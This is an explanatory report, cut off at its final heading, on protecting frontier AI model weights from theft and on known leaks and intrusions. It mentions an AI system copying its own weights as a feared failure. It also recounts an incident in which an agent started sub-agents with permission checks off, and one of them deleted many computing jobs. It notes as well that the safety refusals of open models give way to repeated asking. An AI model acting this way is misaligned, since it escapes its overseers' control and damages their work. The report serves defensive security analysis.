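# How information security can prevent the theft of AI models and make AI governance verifiable

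## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Information security is the protection of data against theft, tampering and loss. At companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the most valuable data is usually the weights of the company's best model, which are a very large set of numbers. Security matters to AI governance because it keeps criminals, disloyal employees and foreign states from stealing powerful models, and because it can let one party check another's claims about its AI work without learning the secrets behind them. These aims conflict, since every inspector with access could leak secrets. An agreement about AI between companies or states would need both theft prevention and verification, and how far the two can be combined is an open question.

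### The weights, and what a thief needs to use them

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, with its weights arranged in layers. The first layer's weights transform the user's text, the next layer's weights transform the result, and so on until the model produces an answer. According to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla 2026), developers start with naive, often random, weights and adjust them repeatedly in response to training data, first an enormous body of text and then a much smaller set of examples suited to the product. Running the finished model is called inference. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights and closed if customers can reach it only through the provider's servers. The most capable models are closed.

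Training is the expensive part, at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars per model according to Rescorla. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive run growing roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. These figures leave out most of the spending behind a frontier model, a model at or near the highest capability of its time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

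The finished model is a file that can be copied as fast as the network allows. The open model *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights stored at about four bits each, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Copying it would take a little over three hours on a connection of one gigabit per second, and under twenty minutes at ten gigabits per second. A thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to go slower, but perhaps not by much. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses minutes to hours as its baseline for covert exfiltration, the removal of data from a protected system without permission.

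To run stolen weights, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the study by the American research organisation RAND that gave the field most of its vocabulary. RAND put the cost of computing power for inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief might infer the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, from the structure of the weights themselves.

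Running a stolen model is slightly harder than that suggests. The half-cent figure applies only if somebody already owns the right machines, and Dell's listing for Kimi K3 pairs it with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Anyone can download software that runs an open model, but the thief of a closed one must also steal the developer's code or write a substitute, which takes engineers who know the field. States and large companies have these machines and engineers. Lone hobbyists mostly lack them, though they can still post the file online for others.

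### Four kinds of loss

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the complete model on machines the developer does not control, and the developer cannot recall it. The thief can also retrain the model cheaply and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, remove safeguards built into the weights.

Attackers can steal algorithmic insights, which are knowledge about how to train and run models well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the study of weights, explains that this knowledge is worth stealing because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable insights can be explained in a short conversation. The paper gives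 the example of the transformer, an idea compact enough to leak at a party and the design underlying today's language models.

Someone who steals an insight still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, but can apply it to every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated. Based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, someone who took the weights would have avoided the whole cost of that model. Someone who took the insights would still have had to pay for a final training run, but could have saved much of the far larger sum spent on finding out what works. The two losses overlap, because access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

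In unauthorised use, an outsider with a stolen password, or an employee exceeding his permissions, runs the model on the developer's own machines without taking the weights. Programs usually access a hosted model with an API key, a long password that programmers sometimes leave in their code by accident. RAND cites a count of 5.5 unprotected secrets, such as API keys and passwords, per thousand code submissions on the hosting site GitHub. The damage from unauthorised use may be serious, but the developer can cut off access once someone notices.

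Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. It requires only the ability to ask the stronger model questions in bulk, which customers have. The quality of the imitation depends on how many answers the distiller collects and how well it trains on them. RAND distinguishes distillation from model extraction, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's answers to its weights. Researchers have used extraction to recover one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about extracting a full model, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

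Different kinds of theft require different defences. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already broken into the server and must send a huge file out over the network, so a cap on outgoing data hinders the theft. The cap does little against distillation, because the attacker collects only the model's ordinary answers to ordinary questions. It does nothing to stop a researcher from describing a training technique in conversation.

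### Who holds the material

Developers and the cloud companies whose data centres they rent hold the most model weights. A frontier model rarely exists in only one place. RAND considers five settings where a developer must protect it: training, research, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its premises. There are also forgotten copies, such as intermediate versions left over from training and temporary duplicates that researchers no longer need.

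Regulators, the second group, can do much of their work without the weights, but a file describing what a model can do and how its developer protects it would be useful to someone trying to steal it.

The third group is outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and often need closer access than customers get. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warned that inconsistent standards and weak access controls in this testing create a risk of theft and tampering, according to ThreatCluster's *RUSI Report Highlights Security Risks in Frontier AI Safety Testing* (2026). Hackers have exploited outsiders' access in other industries. Those who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor that had access to Target's network.

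### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories. Four cover common hacking methods: running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, misusing real passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a neglected backup. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including distillation and extraction.

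The remaining four go well beyond conventional hacking. Attackers can get at data or networks by unusual routes, such as reading a secret from a machine's electrical emissions, which researchers have done from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment. They can gain physical access, with methods ranging from a doctored $180 USB cable to an armed raid. They can compromise a supplier. They can also bribe or blackmail people, or plant a job applicant.

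RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the effort behind an operation, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The examples below are illustrative.

| Class | Comparable effort | An example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist who fires downloaded attack tools at thousands of addresses | SL1 |
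| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for any company with a weak spot | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A disgruntled senior researcher at the developer | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a routine operation | SL4 |
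| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A leading power that has made the theft a national priority | SL5 |

Besides having a larger budget than OC3 attackers, a state at OC4 can intercept communications and give its people legal cover. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. SL2 does not cover insiders (third row), although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

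A security level is a claim about which attackers a system can stop. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders. The wording is weaker at the highest level, SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND attached a benchmark list of measures to each level and described the lists as rough calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a weakness in another, so a company with superb software security can still have its model weights stolen from an unguarded backup.

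To decide which measures belong where, RAND had experts score how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score stands for the likelihood that a single operation succeeds with that technique against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Success means progress towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. A measure against a given vector then entered the scale at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. A few of RAND's rows show the pattern:

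| Attack vector (2024 scores) | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting an insider | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reading emissions and other side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

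These scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion in 2024. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers. They disagreed more about spies, break-ins and state attackers, where the evidence is thinnest because most such operations never become public. On the top levels, some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND warned that the scores might understate the threat, partly because capable states probably have techniques that outside experts do not know about.

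The low numbers on the left of the table have since become less reliable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, expects AI models to empower attackers with few resources. Rescorla judges current models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and thinks attackers have the advantage for now. The second row is therefore probably the most outdated. The scale itself still applies because it ranks operations by capability, so a hobbyist whose AI system does the work of a professional moves up a class. But a company that planned for hobbyists may no longer be protected against them.

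*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, places the frontier companies at roughly SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, as the top level requires, and that developing and deploying the missing measures might take around five years.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

Three tools from cryptography recur wherever people try to keep AI secrets or prove things about them.

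An encryption key is a number used to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Some systems use the same secret key to scramble and restore the data, while others use a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that the owner keeps private.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, often 256 bits, that acts as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same value, the slightest change produces a different one, and nobody should be able to construct two files that share a value. A few dozen characters can therefore identify the full 1.4 terabytes of a model. Commitments use this property to fix a file's contents without revealing them.

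A digital signature combines hashing with public-key cryptography. The signer computes the document's hash and applies a private key to it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document.

All three can fail, as RAND's catalogue of attacks shows. MD5, once a standard hash function, can give two different files the same fingerprint. In 2012 investigators found that attackers had used this flaw to forge a certificate bearing Microsoft's signature and spread the Flame spyware. Attackers can also compromise the company that controls the signing. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company whose signatures certified the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

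Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and an attacker who controls the server at that moment can read them. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that keep out even the machine's owner, are meant to prevent this.

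## Why stolen or leaked models matter for safety

The theft of an AI model could harm people beyond the company that owns it and its shareholders. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) argued that theft makes malicious or careless people more likely to be the first to deploy a very powerful AI system, and that it worsens races between developers, which leaves too little time for safety work. Both worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on global catastrophic risks (GCRs). They called this a common view among people who had studied the question for years, though those people disagreed about the size of each risk.

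### From theft to harm

Model theft is a risk only if someone is both able and willing to steal a model. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) gives reasons to expect that states would be. Governments already thought AI would improve drones, submarine detection and hacking tools, and AI companies held trade secrets worth stealing for economic reasons alone. Intelligence analysts could also read in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, might be strategically decisive. States that believed this would have a reason to steal models whether or not Bostrom was right.

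Intelligence agencies have reason to want a model that can find software flaws, whatever they believe about AGI. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos, which had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Ladish and Heim were less sure that spies would target AGI companies while AGI still looked remote, but models like Mythos weaken that doubt.

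A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, screen requests with separate programs called classifiers, and ban people, but a thief who runs a stolen copy avoids all of these controls. The copy still has the model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can often remove it easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. The analysis was about open models, but a thief with a closed model's weights has the same freedom.

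Someone who steals a model might use it to attack infrastructure or get help with a weapon. Even a thief who means no harm might carelessly run the model before anyone has finished testing it, and with worse monitoring than the developer had. This second risk matters most to people who think advanced AI could escape its owner's control. They also worry about theft without a human thief, and 80,000 Hours includes an AI system copying its own weights elsewhere among the security failures it wants to prevent.

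It also matters whether the thief shares the stolen model. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025), an essay by a member of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, points out that the most capable spy agencies don't want terrorists to have AGI either. They might keep a stolen model to themselves or share it only with allies. If someone posts the weights online, anyone can download them, and the release can't be undone. So a company that can stop criminals and activists, but not a major power, still prevents some of the worst outcomes.

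### What theft does to a lead

The risk of theft affects races between AI developers by reducing the value of waiting to release a model. Zabel and Muehlhauser note in a footnote that leaders who are comfortably ahead will probably spend more on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. However, releasing a model early does not protect its weights, and it may make theft more likely, since serving customers puts copies on more machines.

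Suppose a developer wants six months to test a finished model, and each month carries the same independent chance *p* of theft. The probability that the weights are not stolen in *n* months is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 10% a month, the chance of no theft during the six months is 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 2%, it is about 89%.

| Monthly chance of theft | No theft in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
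| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 78% |

These rates are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can supply real ones, but they show how the pressure works. At 10% a month, a manager can argue that an untested copy will quite possibly be running somewhere before the tests end, so waiting gives up revenue and adds little safety. That argument is much weaker at 2%.

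This calculation leaves out several things. A thief needs time to get the model running. If that takes two months, only thefts in the first four months can spoil a six-month test, and the odds improve to 66% and 92%. But a nearly finished model is also worth stealing, and adding the last three months of training to the six of testing lowers the odds to 39% and 83%. Months are also not independent in practice, because an intruder inside the network in March is probably still there in April.

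The largest omission is that rivals can also catch up through their own work. If they have a separate 10% chance each month of matching the model without stealing it, the developer keeps its lead for six months with probability (0.9 × 0.9)^6, or 28%, under the weaker security and (0.98 × 0.9)^6, or 47%, under the stronger. Better security then adds about 19 percentage points, compared with about 35 when rivals can catch up only by theft. How much theft matters therefore depends on how close rivals are to matching the model themselves, and much of the criticism of the argument begins with this dependence.

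### Models that anyone can download

The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, which raises the question of why a model's weights need guarding if something nearly as good will soon be free. Epoch AI put the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months if an open model counts as caught up when it is not significantly worse than the closed one, and at six months if it must score higher. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

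For hacking, where the danger is most concrete, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months as of October 2026. It also describes an experiment where GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Because the model is open, criminals can get this ability without stealing anything.

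In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights that 235 companies signed. The signatories treated weak security at closed developers as a reason for openness, endorsing the letter's claim that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His reservation is about models with dangerous capabilities, which are also the ones whose theft matters.

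The published lags probably understate what a thief would gain. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. Epoch AI suspects the same problem and adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

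That last point probably matters most. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement. Open models then take another three to seven months to catch up, so someone who steals an unreleased model gets a head start of six to sixteen months over someone who waits for a free equivalent. The total is rough because the first range is a guess from 2025, but it is much longer than 93 days.

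Even a lag of a few months between closed and open models can be useful. AISI sees it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Defenders lose that time if a closed model is stolen. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

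In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that Chinese models should be judged by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. A system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not an American one is better. The same reasoning applies to theft. Stealing a model adds little danger once a freely available model can do the same damage, but the first model to cross a dangerous threshold deserves protection however small its lead. The open-weights objection is therefore close to decisive for last year's flagship model but weak for an unreleased model with a new dangerous ability.

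### Knowledge that spreads without spies

A critic can accept everything above and still think espionage is a minor channel, because capability also spreads through published papers, staff who change employers, and distillation. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, concedes much of this in his 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He thinks most algorithmic secrets would cost too much to protect because they are so easy to pass on.

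He replies that such secrets matter only when somebody uses them to make better weights or to run weights more effectively. Weights are also more practical to guard, he says, because they are huge and almost nobody, even among the companies' researchers, needs to handle them directly. On distillation, he notes that DeepSeek's R1 model trailed OpenAI's best on various benchmarks, whether or not DeepSeek had trained it partly on OpenAI's answers. He expects that an imitation will sometimes not be enough and an attacker will still want the original.

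Brundage also expected rising training costs and American export controls on chips to keep US companies ahead. The record since then only modestly supports this. Epoch AI put the average lag for open models at three months from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, so the gap has neither closed nor widened much. The channels he thinks are too burdensome to block are probably part of the reason it hasn't widened more.

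*Implications of the AI security gap* takes the objection further. It argues that even if the first company to build AGI could resist every spy, other Western groups, and perhaps Chinese ones, would probably build it within a year. Perfect security would then delay the spread of AGI by less than a year, and stopping further spread would require something else in that time, such as government intervention. The paper still favors security, because how many groups have such a system, and what kind of groups they are, may matter a great deal.

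The argument that AI capabilities will spread even without theft is stronger when a model's advantage comes from a technique that others can apply cheaply, or when thousands of customers can query the model. It is much weaker for an expensive model that has never left the company, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and knowing how the developer trained it doesn't give them the chips to train their own.

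### A bigger prize for the winner

Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that theft makes races worse, but some writers have since argued that security could make them worse. Jordan's *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* (2025) compares two extreme worlds. In one, anybody can steal any model, so nobody gains an advantage by paying to train one. In the other, theft is impossible and the first country or company to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone has a huge incentive to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, adds that a state fears falling behind less if it expects to steal the winner's model soon afterwards.

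Jordan saw a problem with his own argument. If theft destroyed the value of a lead, investors should have avoided companies with weak security, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One explanation is that investors are paying for a customer base, which is hard to steal. A foreign intelligence service can run a stolen model, but it can't readily sell subscriptions to the developer's customers. The AI Futures Project also thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, so better security couldn't speed them up much.

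The two claims about racing apply at different times. The prospect of keeping a model secure affects how hard rivals race to build it, while the risk of theft affects how long the leader dares to pause once it is ahead. The first effect looks small for today's commercial models, which have attracted heavy investment despite poor security. It could be serious for a system that governments expected to settle a military contest, because the system's value would lie in exclusive possession. Jordan grants that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

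### Secrecy, power and slower safety research

Protecting a model means deciding who can have access to it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but objects that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the related point that ordinary users can only really own an AI system if they have its weights. The problem would be worse if governments merged the leading companies to protect their models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that a single project might be easier to secure, but would concentrate power and give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI.

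An essay by the AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which a company reaches AGI and tells only a few dozen staff and some officials. These few people judge whether the system is trustworthy, under pressure and with little outside expertise, because every outsider they consult could leak the secret. They may wrongly conclude that the system is safe. If it is safe, they hold enormous power and may be tempted to keep it. A whistleblower would look like a traitor. Secrecy of this kind excludes people who might correct a mistake, and it does not necessarily keep out spies. The essay compares the scenario to the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated even though it was hidden from Congress.

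*Implications of the AI security gap* argues that strong security may also slow safety research, and slow it more than work on capabilities. Much current safety work involves experimenting on the most powerful model available, so many people need access to it. Under tight rules, researchers wait for approval, see fewer of their colleagues' results and may not be able to use the newest models as assistants. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is especially affected because the data it needs to export might reveal the weights. The paper nonetheless describes this as a minimal sacrifice for a company building something that could cause extreme harm.

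Whether the downside of stronger security is minimal depends on the competition, as the earlier calculation shows. Suppose stronger security cuts the monthly chance of theft from 10% to 2% but halves the speed of testing, so that six months of work takes twelve. With no rivals nearby, the slowdown is worth accepting, because the chance of avoiding theft until testing ends rises from 53% to 78%. But if rivals also have a 10% chance each month of catching up without theft, the extra security makes things worse by lowering the developer's chance of finishing its tests still in the lead from 28% to 22%. Brundage, who supports stronger security, says that a company could not tolerate a 50% slowdown in a race this close. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better tools.

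The main answer to these worries is to be precise about what has to stay secret. The AI Futures Project proposes protecting the weights while opening up almost everything else. Companies would publish their internal models' scores on important tests, along with a written case for why the models are safe, and let staff criticise that case in public. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use, which wouldn't require sharing the weights.

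This also has drawbacks. If ten thousand people can query a model, any of them could try to distil it. Some interpretability work needs the weights, so those researchers would have to do it inside the secure facility. The essay concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but argues that China's government would find out most of them anyway. *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) breaks the matter into separate decisions about who sees algorithmic secrets, who gets live access to data centres, and who learns of experiments and how soon.

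Customers and critics can examine a publicly sold model even if the company guards its weights closely, so the objection about secrecy is weakest for such a model. It is strongest for a powerful model that only its developer uses, whose theft would also do the most damage.

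## Known leaks and how well developers are protected now

There appears to be no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The incidents that have come to light since 2023 are mostly smaller: someone passed on files they had permission to hold, an employee took documents, or an outsider obtained a key. They show which of the routes in RAND's catalogue people have used against AI companies.

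### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and sent the files to researchers who applied and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download the files over BitTorrent. Because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files, with little effect. Within days hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had weighed the risks. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

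The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An employee of a customer with early access posted a compressed copy of an older model whose weights Mistral had not published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak.

Neither leak required hacking, and neither is known to have caused serious harm. But LLaMA was well behind the best closed models of its day, and Meta had already shared it with many people outside the company, so its leak is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model that a company is trying to keep to itself.

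### Stolen knowledge

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

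The fullest public record of a theft from an AI developer comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered the chips on which Google trains large models, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors alleged that he avoided detection partly by pasting the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDFs before uploading them. Rongshu, a Chinese company, offered him the job of chief technology officer while he was still at Google. In 2023 he founded another Chinese company, Zhisuan, which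 planned to rebuild Google's computing platform for use in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. On 20 August, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge had thrown out some of the convictions. These were the espionage counts. The judge held that the evidence did not show Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

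On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Business Today gives as $25,000 and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives as $2,500. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

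On the court's findings, the case was not a state operation. Ding took knowledge of how to build the machinery for training, which counts as algorithmic insights in a broad sense, but he took no model weights. It is worrying how little skill he needed. The judge considered him a feeble thief, yet he kept copying files for a year at a company with one of the best security teams in the industry.

In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has since pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). If the accusation is true, the engineer was presumably trying to record conversations rather than copy files.

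### Borrowed keys and a way in through a supplier

In April 2026 a few contractors used Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without permission. They worked for companies that Anthropic pays to label data and rate its models' answers, and they exploited a flaw in the data-collection platform to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) relies on Anthropic's own account of the incident. The route was open for several weeks and led to Mythos Preview for about two of them. The model was running without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, cut off access within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

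Without the tip, Anthropic might not have noticed this unauthorised use. The company also disclosed that about 50,000 people had worked through the same platforms over eleven months with the biological classifiers off, and that the setting that disabled the classifiers had also disabled logging of anything they would have flagged. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of the vendors. RAND's experts had judged that planting a job candidate was realistic only for states, but they were considering jobs at the developer itself, and a job at a labelling contractor is much easier to get.

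Cathedral, a security start-up, said that in October 2026 its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with Claude. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral exaggerated the danger and whether it broke the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

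Anthropic can fairly say that it keeps its models outside its business systems, and a company could reasonably protect the two differently. But internal messages, which the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023, are still a good place to start an attack on the weights, because an intruder can learn from them who has access to what.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic published a misuse report that also named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

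Chinese officials had already answered this charge in talks that July, reportedly by defending distillation as a standard technique. Reuters, which described the talks in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), also reported disagreement about how much distillation matters. One unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

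The officials are right about the technique. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is that the distillers lacked permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. Distilling without permission is closer to breach of contract than to theft, at least where the distiller opened an ordinary account. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation helped Chinese developers, because the people who know what went into a Chinese model's training data have strong reasons not to say.

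Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the model trained on them actually improves at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. The most valuable part of a transcript is the model's reasoning, because a model trained on the steps learns more than one trained only on the result. Claude therefore shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. As a second defence, a smaller model paraphrases and shortens the text Claude writes between tool uses.

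To test the defences, Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its live service. The gain from distillation fell clearly in coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. As of July the defences applied only to the model Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to evade them. Anthropic also expects that stealing the weights will become more attractive as it becomes harder to copy a model by questioning it.

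### Whether anyone would know

The lack of a known theft by a state is limited evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Intelligence agencies do not announce their successes, and a developer that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its smaller loss.

An accident at Anthropic shows how easily a security failure can go unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs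 but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters. If an agent or a person had copied something instead of deleting it, there would have been no missing jobs to alert the company.

However, Chinese companies probably do not have stolen copies of American models, since they distil those models in bulk and would have less need to if they had the originals. This does not rule out the possibility that an intelligence service has stolen a model and kept it to itself.

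The companies are acting as if the threat is real. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The article quotes the head of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, as saying that spies now target large technology companies much as they target countries.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are rated

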